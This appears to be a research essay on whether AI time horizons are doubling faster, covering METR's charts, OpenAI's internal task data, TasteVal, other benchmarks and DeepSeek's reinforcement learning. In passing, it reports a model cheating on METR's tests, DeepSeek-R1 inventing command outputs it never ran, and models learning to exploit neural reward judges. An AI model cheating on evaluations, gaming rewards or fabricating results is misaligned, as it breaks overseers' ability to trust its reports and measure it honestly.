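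Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence that the gap is widening. He reports that the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A widening gap is the form of the realism objection that would matter for the speedup. But his data start seven months after the end of the fits that give a four-month doubling time, and he compares them with extrapolated horizons rather than METR's measurements of the same models.

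## Models released after the claim as a test of it

METR published its TH1.1 doubling times on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody could have chosen a starting year, task suite or curve with that model in mind, so it is a fairer test of the four-month claim than another refit of the 2023–2025 models. METR added the model to its chart on 20 February and, after a correction on 3 March, estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

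### What each trend predicted for February 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so a doubling time of D days predicts a horizon of 60 × 2^(346/D) minutes for it. A seven-month doubling time (213 days) gives 1.6 doublings and about 3.1 hours. A four-month doubling time (122 days) gives 2.8 doublings and 7.1 hours, and METR's 89 days gives 3.9 doublings and 14.8 hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours lies between the two faster predictions, and the lower end of its interval is well above 3.1 hours.

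However, the answer depends on the starting model. The table repeats the calculation starting from each of the other 2025 frontier models with published TH1.1 values. METR did not publish these predictions, which are extrapolated from its January horizons and the release dates.

| Starting model | Days to Opus 4.6 | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 346 | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | 14.8 hours |
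| o3 | 295 | 5.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 20.1 hours |
| GPT-5 | 182 | 6.4 hours | 10.0 hours | 14.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 6.8 hours | 8.1 hours | 9.4 hours |

The old pace of doubling every seven months clearly fails to predict Claude Opus 4.6's horizon only when the extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from o3, it predicts 5.3 hours, exactly the bottom of the interval, and starting from either of the two later models, it predicts a value well inside it. Claude Opus 4.6's result is therefore compatible with horizons having jumped once at o3 and then gone back to doubling every seven months, but only if METR's estimate is too high by a factor of about two.

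Scatter alone around the old trend is a much worse explanation. A time horizon that started at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and doubled every 207 days would reach only two hours by February 2026, less than half the interval's lower bound.

Fitting a line to several models gives a fairer forecast than extrapolating from one. The least-squares line with the 131-day doubling time, fitted to the seven printed TH1.1 frontier values since 2023, predicted a time horizon of 7 hours for the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The faster line, fitted to the five values since 2024, predicted 13 hours and came closer. But the models scatter widely around the slower line, and its 95% prediction interval runs from under an hour to 55 hours, so one new model isn't enough to show which line is better.

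METR's staff warned against reading much into the figure. Lee quotes David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, which was 14 and a half hours before the correction, to eight or 20 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also double that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. It is safer to say that the first model released after the claim landed where a doubling every three to four months would put it, with an error too wide to rule out the one-off jump.

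### Claude Mythos Preview and the refitted trend

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The model came about a year after o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes. Over a year, that horizon would grow to 6.6 hours at the old pace and to 16 hours if it doubled every four months. Because 6.6 hours is below the whole interval, Mythos Preview is the best single piece of horizon evidence against the idea that horizons jumped at o3 and then went back to growing at the old pace.

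Mythos Preview is still only one model, and its margin over the old trend shrinks if the extrapolation starts later. Starting from GPT-5, the old pace would have given a time horizon of about eight hours by the spring of 2026, just below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. The estimate for Mythos Preview is also at the limit of what the suite can reliably measure. The model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, so its result may be another one-off jump.

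The TH1.1 record stops after that. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June but got no usable data point, because the result depended on how its staff treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). The test on unseen data therefore consists of a handful of models from the winter and spring of 2026, and the two most important come from the same company.

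Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's public data in October 2026 for *The Customer Is the Builder*, an economic study of whether firms will write their own software instead of buying it. They found that time horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR's own fit in January had given 131 days. The two estimates are close even though METR's March correction had lowered recent horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, for example, gives Claude Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours in the October data file, down from about 5.3 hours in January.

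That stability is good evidence that the pace since 2023 did not slow in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether it sped up further. A model that could do 60-hour tasks would be reported on TH1.1 as "at least 16 hours" or with a very wide interval, so the trend measured on this suite could hardly have steepened even if capabilities were growing faster.

### A forecast that lasted five weeks

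On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 would have given about 50 hours by then, which is above her 80th percentile.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared 37 days later. It was 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach Cotra's median forecast. In her follow-up on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the 12-hour figure too noisy to take literally and looked at the individual tasks instead. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer thought it very plausible that agents would fail half of their 24-hour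 tasks by December. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings in 329 days, or one every 108 days. Her revision therefore implies a rate close to the fit since 2024. She made it after one surprising model, but her reasons don't depend on the fitted curve.

Cotra also raised a difficulty that bears on any later speedup. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split among several people, but a team can usually work in parallel on parts of a project that would take one person months. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself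 take two months.

Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Team time and solo time had been very similar for the tasks METR had used so far, which ranged from a second to perhaps 20 hours, but the two could diverge quickly on longer tasks. If Cunningham is right, horizons in solo working time would start to grow faster than exponentially at about the lengths that 2026 models reached, even if the underlying rate of improvement stayed the same. A steeper trend above 20 hours would then be partly a result of measuring in solo time.

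### METR's longer suite

METR responded to the ceiling by creating a new suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on the public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research and development. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but it is harder to tell whether they grew at the four-month rate. Switching task suites can by itself change the measured slope, as the move from TH1 to TH1.1 did. A doubling time from the new suite can confirm one from the old suite only to the extent that METR measured the same models on both.

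The time humans need for each task is a bigger source of uncertainty here than before. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. Most long tasks will therefore have estimated times, and if the errors in those estimates grow with task length, they can make a steady trend appear to speed up or slow down.

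Newsroom America's summary also gives the doubling time in METR's original March 2025 chart as four months, when the chart showed seven. By late 2026, the four-month figure had replaced the long-run one in general reporting and become the baseline for judging the next speedup.

### Growth on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data on the same question from real research tasks rather than tasks designed as tests. It estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents complete these tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

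Fitting METR's success curve to these four numbers, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's own work. OpenAI did not publish this calculation, and each curve is fitted to only two points, the minimum needed.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
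| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The horizons are far shorter than METR's, as one would expect from untidy work. The 50% horizon still grew at a pace between METR's old and new trends. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success rates rose almost as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones and the curve became flatter.

This probably explains a good part of the disagreement between METR's chart and Naam, who uses OpenAI's 80% horizon to argue that real work lags behind the extrapolations. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate on METR's suites, but they may not have on OpenAI's tasks. The 80% figures in the table are well below two hours, outside the range of the data, so they depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

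Changes in the mix of tasks could also distort these rates. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology news report, relays OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The true growth was faster than these rates imply if researchers delegated harder work in October than in March, and slower if they learned to delegate work that agents do well, such as monitoring training runs, where the success rate is 79%.

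### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best case for a further speedup, beyond the one in 2024–2025, comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there with access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. They scored Anthropic's models with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, those scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from their report. METR's overall judgement has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

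METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, starts at about the time Epoch AI's frontier began rising faster, and it covers o1, o3 and the rest of the reasoning period. The baseline therefore already includes the 2024 speedup. If the pace has really nearly doubled relative to that baseline, this is an additional speedup, and the four-month doubling is the slower pace it replaced.

Single outlying models do not seem to produce the result. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers and covers AI risk, reports that METR changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out particular models, and that almost every version still gave a pace about twice as fast. Three of the models are internal, stronger than anything Anthropic had released, and are the main evidence that the trend is not a single step at Mythos.

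METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the total speedup is 1.9 times, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would run at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. Staff told METR the help came mainly from assisting human researchers and only in small part from work Claude did by itself. The timing also fits, since Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at a stretch around October 2025. But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to a year later.

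Outsiders can't check that share. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public evidence is mainly the benchmark trend and the interviews, and interviews in which people assess their own productivity are poor evidence by themselves.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI and computing power, offers a rival explanation based on spending. Anthropic trained Mythos in a much bigger run than its earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time gain. Allowing for that gain, he estimates that the benchmark trend is only about 1.4 times the old pace. This is the same level-shift argument that was made about o3. His figure is below METR's statistical interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3, so he and METR disagree less than it first appears.

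METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but that does not quite answer Ord. A company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate and still use much of it in occasional large training runs, and a trend that ends soon after an unusually large one will look steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in the public version. He is right about the report's structure, but readers can't see the other evidence and would have to take it on trust. The models released over the next year will help distinguish the two explanations, because a one-off gain from a bigger run would leave them on a line parallel to the old trend, while a lasting acceleration would carry them further above it.

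Anthropic's speedup is also smaller when measured against other developers' models instead of its own past ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. Catching up would raise one company's slope without raising the industry's, and the industry-wide numbers are consistent with that. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since late 2024. The different starting dates could easily explain the gap.

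Some sceptics still changed their minds. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Ryan Greenblatt had thought in August 2025 that the data might show a one-time bump at o3. He had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said the report showed that he had been seriously wrong.

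### The December 2025 break in TasteVal

A separate measurement also shows a change at the end of 2025. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments, a skill it defines as experimental research taste. The model under test describes each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it on one graphics processor and reports the result, so the model under test writes no code. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting data for training a language model, and each run gets 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two to a task, and their best attempt on each task is the baseline.

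The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, its multiplier is 2. Across frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025. After the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the expert baseline (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

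TasteVal shows no visible break when reasoning models arrived. Its slow period covers o1, o3 and GPT-5, and the steep part starts 15 months after o1-preview. TasteVal therefore does not support a speedup in 2024, and it roughly agrees with METR's date for the change at Anthropic.

When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores from the same runs, they found no acceleration. The frontier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both results can be true because extra hours late in a run usually bring only small improvements, so a model that ends slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score long before. For example, an expert might spend the last 20 of 40 hours going from 90% to 100% of their final score. A slightly better model could reach 100% in 20 hours and double its multiplier, while its final score rose by perhaps a tenth.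 Small, steady gains can therefore look like a sudden break once models come close to human level.

Jaffe and Sherburn prefer the multiplier because needing half as many experiments helps a researcher as much as a second graphics processor, which makes the multiplier a natural input to forecasts of AI research. It is less persuasive as evidence that the models themselves began improving faster in December 2025, because the final scores come from the same runs and grew at an unchanged rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also caution that a different set of tasks, compute budget, coding agent or group of experts could change the doubling time. The new slope depends entirely on the few models released since the break, each with a wide error, much as the first claim of four months depended on six models from 2024.

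## Other test suites and work that is hard to score

The four-month figure comes almost entirely from software tasks that a program can score. If AI agents' progress has sped up in general, other benchmarks and work that only a person can judge should show a similar pace. Other benchmarks cover many fields, but the human completion times they use are often guesses. There is little evidence on work that people have to judge, and most of it dates from the autumn of 2026.

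### METR's nine other benchmarks

For its July 2025 study, METR relied mostly on published scores. It picked nine existing benchmarks for which many leading models had results and the human time per task could at least be estimated. They include graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), maths contest problems (MATH and a mock AIME), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), tasks on a computer desktop and on websites (OSWorld and WebArena), and driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software. METR found a median doubling time of about four months across the nine, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months.

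Few of these benchmarks came with timed human attempts, so METR estimated task lengths in other ways. For GPQA it averaged the time estimates of two experts, and for OSWorld it used the length of recorded demonstrations. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 MATH problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench he used his own approximate times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For the mock AIME he divided the three-hour exam among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest.

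When METR knew people's success rate on a test suite, it divided the human time by that rate, which gives the expected time until somebody succeeds. People completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR counted each task as 1.38 times as long as its demonstration. METR didn't make this adjustment for its own suite, because many of the human failures there had causes that don't apply to models.

METR also had to allow for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests. The success curve becomes

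p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly, for example one in four. A model facing a four-option question exactly as long as its time horizon then succeeds 62.5% of the time, because it has a 50% chance of solving the question and a one-in-four chance of guessing right when it doesn't.

Many leaderboards publish only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. In those cases METR assumed the average β from its own suite and searched for the h that reproduces the total score. At that β, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. (This β is 0.87 in the formula used here, but 0.6 in the post because length is measured there in doublings.)

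This shortcut can make growth look too fast. If half of a benchmark's tasks take ten minutes and half take 40, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 20 minutes whatever the value of β. A model that scores 80% has a horizon of 1.9 hours if β is 0.87, as METR assumes, but only about an hour if β is 1.5. The improvement from 50% to 80% is therefore 2.5 doublings under METR's assumption but 1.6 if the true value is 1.5. METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks where it also had finer data, and found a steeper trend on LiveCodeBench for this reason. The rougher data also gave steeper trends for GPQA and the AIME, though missing models probably explain the AIME result. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

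### Fast and slow domains

| Domain | 50% time horizon in the July 2025 study | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, coding | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | none |

Software was near the middle of the fast group, so METR's suite does not look like an outlier. This makes it somewhat less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the four-month pace.

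Agents' time horizons are much shorter for computer use than for intellectual domains, but they have not grown more slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, and METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. Poor tools may explain part of the lag. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

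The slowest domain, driving, needed a different method. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and converted the distances that Tesla owners reported into time. If failures come at a constant rate, half of all trips fail within 0.69 times the average interval between failures. By this measure, Tesla's horizon grew by 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, a little slower than the 17 months at the slow end of METR's stated range. The result describes one company's product, used by drivers who may switch it on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, a competitor that runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead.

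The study is better evidence of how fast time horizons grew than of whether growth sped up. METR calculated each doubling time from the dates when the trend passed the 2nd and 98th percentiles of that benchmark's task lengths, so each figure covers a different period. The first model in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. METR found no domain where growth was slowing and described the trends as exponential or slightly faster than exponential. But a benchmark that starts in 2024 could show a four-month doubling even if progress in its field had always been that fast. Evidence of a change in the growth rate in other fields comes mainly from Epoch AI's indexes, where progress sped up with reasoning models on the maths index but not on WeirdML.

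Estimates of how long people take matter more on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own suite. Success falls much faster with task length on LiveCodeBench than it does on METR's tasks. The two would match if hard problems took people 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of the five times that Kwa assumed. METR thinks that unlikely, but if it were true, the horizon would be growing more than twice as fast as the study found, because the same improvement would represent a larger increase in human time.

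Benchmarks also tend to cover work on which AI improves quickly. They have to be cheap to run and score, which makes their tasks easy to train on, and METR suspects that designers favour fields where they expect progress soon. The nine benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. If slow fields rarely get benchmarks, the median doubling time across benchmarks will be shorter than the median across all kinds of work.

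### Where length did not predict difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder. METR dropped a benchmark from its main analysis when doubling the task length cut the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28 for more than half the models.

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, failed that test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that shallow decline to a 50% success rate gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because video length matters so little. To check whether long irrelevant stretches of video were the reason, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video the answer depends on. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant length, and the interval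 around that estimate included zero.

METR's explanation is that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. If a task has n steps and an agent gets each right with probability q, it completes the task with probability qⁿ, so tasks with more steps are harder. A question about an hour of film may still need only two or three facts from it, whereas debugging a program for an hour usually involves many more steps than debugging one for five minutes.

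Price doesn't work as a stand-in for the time a task takes either. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs with the fees clients paid, and o1's success on them had no significant relationship to the fee. This surprised METR because the jobs require skills similar to those its own suite tests.

Task length can also become a weaker predictor of difficulty as models improve, which could make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that take experts longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most questions right, did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. A nearly flat success curve crosses 50% at an extremely long task length, so the last few points of improvement in accuracy would add many doublings to the time horizon. METR left out individual results with this problem. On METR's own suite, on LiveCodeBench and on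 the mock AIME, the curve was about as steep for strong models as for weak ones.

### The UK's cyber horizons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated its own time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and in May it said the newest models were above both trends.

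At the February pace, time horizons grow nearly sixfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the November pace. The February figure comes from a different organisation than METR but is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. It is probably the best check on METR's estimate outside general software, though the two organisations test models from the same few companies and METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks.

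The 4.7-month doubling time is less convincing as evidence that growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, because the period it covers starts at that point. METR's doubling times also shorten when the fit starts in 2024. Some of the drop from eight months to 4.7 may therefore come from the starting date and some from the models released between the two estimates. The models above both lines in May could mean that growth had sped up again or that capabilities had jumped once, and Claude Mythos Preview's position on METR's chart is ambiguous in the same way. As with coding, a program can usually check whether a cyberattack worked, which makes cyber tasks easier to train on.

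### Work that people have to judge

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that need human judgment to score. In one, models designed a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

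Models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably meet METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would use.

These grades can't be turned into a doubling time. If models go from below a threshold to just above it in twelve months, their time horizons could have doubled every seven months (1.7 doublings) or every four (three doublings). Estimating a doubling time would require tasks of many lengths and graders who apply the same standard each year. TasteVal comes closer to measuring a growth rate for research judgement, but whether the pace appears to have changed depends on whether one uses its multiplier or its final scores. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor,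 a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

OpenAI's staff have described a small change in who supplies research ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news report on the company's November data, says that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for either model. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone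 scales it up.

These are recollections from employees of the company that sells the tool, and the two releases are only about two months apart. They are consistent with METR's grades, which also put models near the threshold of usefulness on open-ended work in late 2026. Neither source can show that a speedup began in 2024, because nobody was collecting comparable judgements then.

### OpenAI's research tasks

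OpenAI's internal data cover work between these two extremes. The tasks are real, and many have no automatic test. The rough five-month doubling time worked out earlier for the 50% horizon comes from the success rates that OpenAI reported for March and October 2026.

That calculation, which is not OpenAI's own, uses the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour ones. In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β was 1, and the 50% horizon was 0.30 × 2.8 hours, or about 50 minutes. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length now divided the odds by only 1.58, so β was log₂(1.58) = 0.66, and the 50% horizon was 0.85^(1/0.66) × 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. The horizon therefore doubled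 1.4 times in seven months.

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Infobae reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

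Agents did far better on communication, which is hard to score automatically, than on serving software, which engineers can test. That order doesn't fit a simple division in which agents succeed where a program can check the answer and fail elsewhere. But the categories probably differ in length and difficulty, and a written summary may have to meet a lower standard than code that must run fast without errors. The breakdown also covers only one period, so it can't show which kinds of work improved fastest, and a claim about verifiable tasks would need that evidence.

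It does show how much the choice of tasks can affect the trend. At those rates, agents given equal amounts of monitoring and serving code would average 52%. If three-quarters of the work were monitoring, the average would be 65.5% with no improvement in the model. OpenAI has warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. With an increase that large, the kind of work they delegated probably changed too.

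### Naam's argument from the 80% horizon

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares companies' internal results with horizons predicted from benchmarks. His rule of thumb is that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, which by this rule is a doubling about every four months.

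He puts the real 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, whose AI division published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer. He set the OpenAI figure higher than the company's own to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools, so the gap would be wider without his adjustment. He finds that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

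A gap of that size does not necessarily mean that the growth rates differ. METR compares its agents with people new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave real work three to four times behind the benchmarks. If that factor stayed constant, both trends would have the same doubling time.

His more important claim, already discussed among the objections to METR's tasks, is that the gap widened between June and October 2026. At the pace he is testing, four months allows only one doubling, so his case rests on whether a horizon of some minutes doubled once. A change in which tasks people delegate could hide a single doubling or create the appearance of one. Google published data for only one period, so it offers no second growth rate.

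Naam's reading and the five-month doubling time differ because the success curve flattened between March and October, so the success rate a reader picks decides the doubling time:

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

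The rates in this table come from the same two curves, so they are not separate findings. Naam's 16 minutes includes the upward adjustment, so its close match with the 16 minutes here is partly luck.

A small error in one figure would remove most of the disagreement. If October's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would be as steep as it was in March, and the 80% horizon would have grown from 13 minutes to 36, doubling in under five months instead of 19. The 50% horizon would double at nearly the same rate. The 80% trend would look much better even though success on long tasks was worse, which is a good reason not to rely on an 80% horizon extrapolated from long tasks.

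Naam's series is more detailed than these two bands, and OpenAI's chart may well give a better estimate of the short end than two points can. He may also be right about what matters in practice, since a researcher who wants to leave an agent unattended cares about tasks it nearly always completes, and on real work those were still short in October 2026. None of this evidence covers the 2024–2025 speedup, because the monthly success rates that OpenAI first published in September 2026 begin in January 2026.

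## Reinforcement learning, agentic training and longer reasoning as causes

Developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning, trained models to write long chains of thought, and let them use more compute on each task. Epoch AI warns that these changes arrived within a few months of one another, so its comparison of reasoning models with other models can't separate their effects. This matters for forecasts because each source of improvement could run out at a different time.

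### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most leading developers have disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. The main exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model behind its chat model, DeepSeek-V3. A base model is a network that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing.

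Each training step used 32 questions from maths, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them all. It compared final answers to maths problems with the known solutions and ran code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the required format.

The algorithm then scored each answer against its group:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

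where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable. A cap on how much any one answer can count, and a penalty for drifting away from a recent copy of the model, keep the steps small.

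If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is 15%. The method therefore needs a large supply of problems near the limit of what the model can do. As the model improves, it starts to solve harder problems some of the time, so the same method can keep producing gains as long as there are enough compute and problems.

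Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and the model increasingly rechecked its reasoning and tried other approaches. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and accuracy and answer length jumped.

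DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. R1-Zero therefore trained only on questions with checkable answers, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, the model meant for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning, and used learned judges only for qualities such as helpfulness.

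### Agentic training

Each of R1-Zero's attempts at a maths problem was a single piece of text. In agentic training, an attempt is a whole run of commands and edits, and the algorithm applies the run's final score to every action the model took. A useless command in a successful run therefore gets the same credit as the useful ones, and these errors average out only over many runs. Each attempt also takes longer and costs more than a maths answer.

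Small improvements in reliability can greatly lengthen time horizons, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 23 steps. At 98.5%, it has an even chance at about 46 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can do, and so does learning to notice and repair half of its mistakes.

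METR's tests of DeepSeek's models give some idea of how a model behaves without much agentic training. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), V3 seemed to have had little or no such training and behaved more like a chatbot. It sometimes repeated one action many times or concluded that it had a solution when it didn't. In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 sometimes invented the output of commands it had never run, and it was bad at debugging its own code. METR was unsure how much basic agentic training would help. It speculated in both reports that such training could raise the models' abilities significantly, but in the summary of the V3 report it guessed that the results wouldn't change much.

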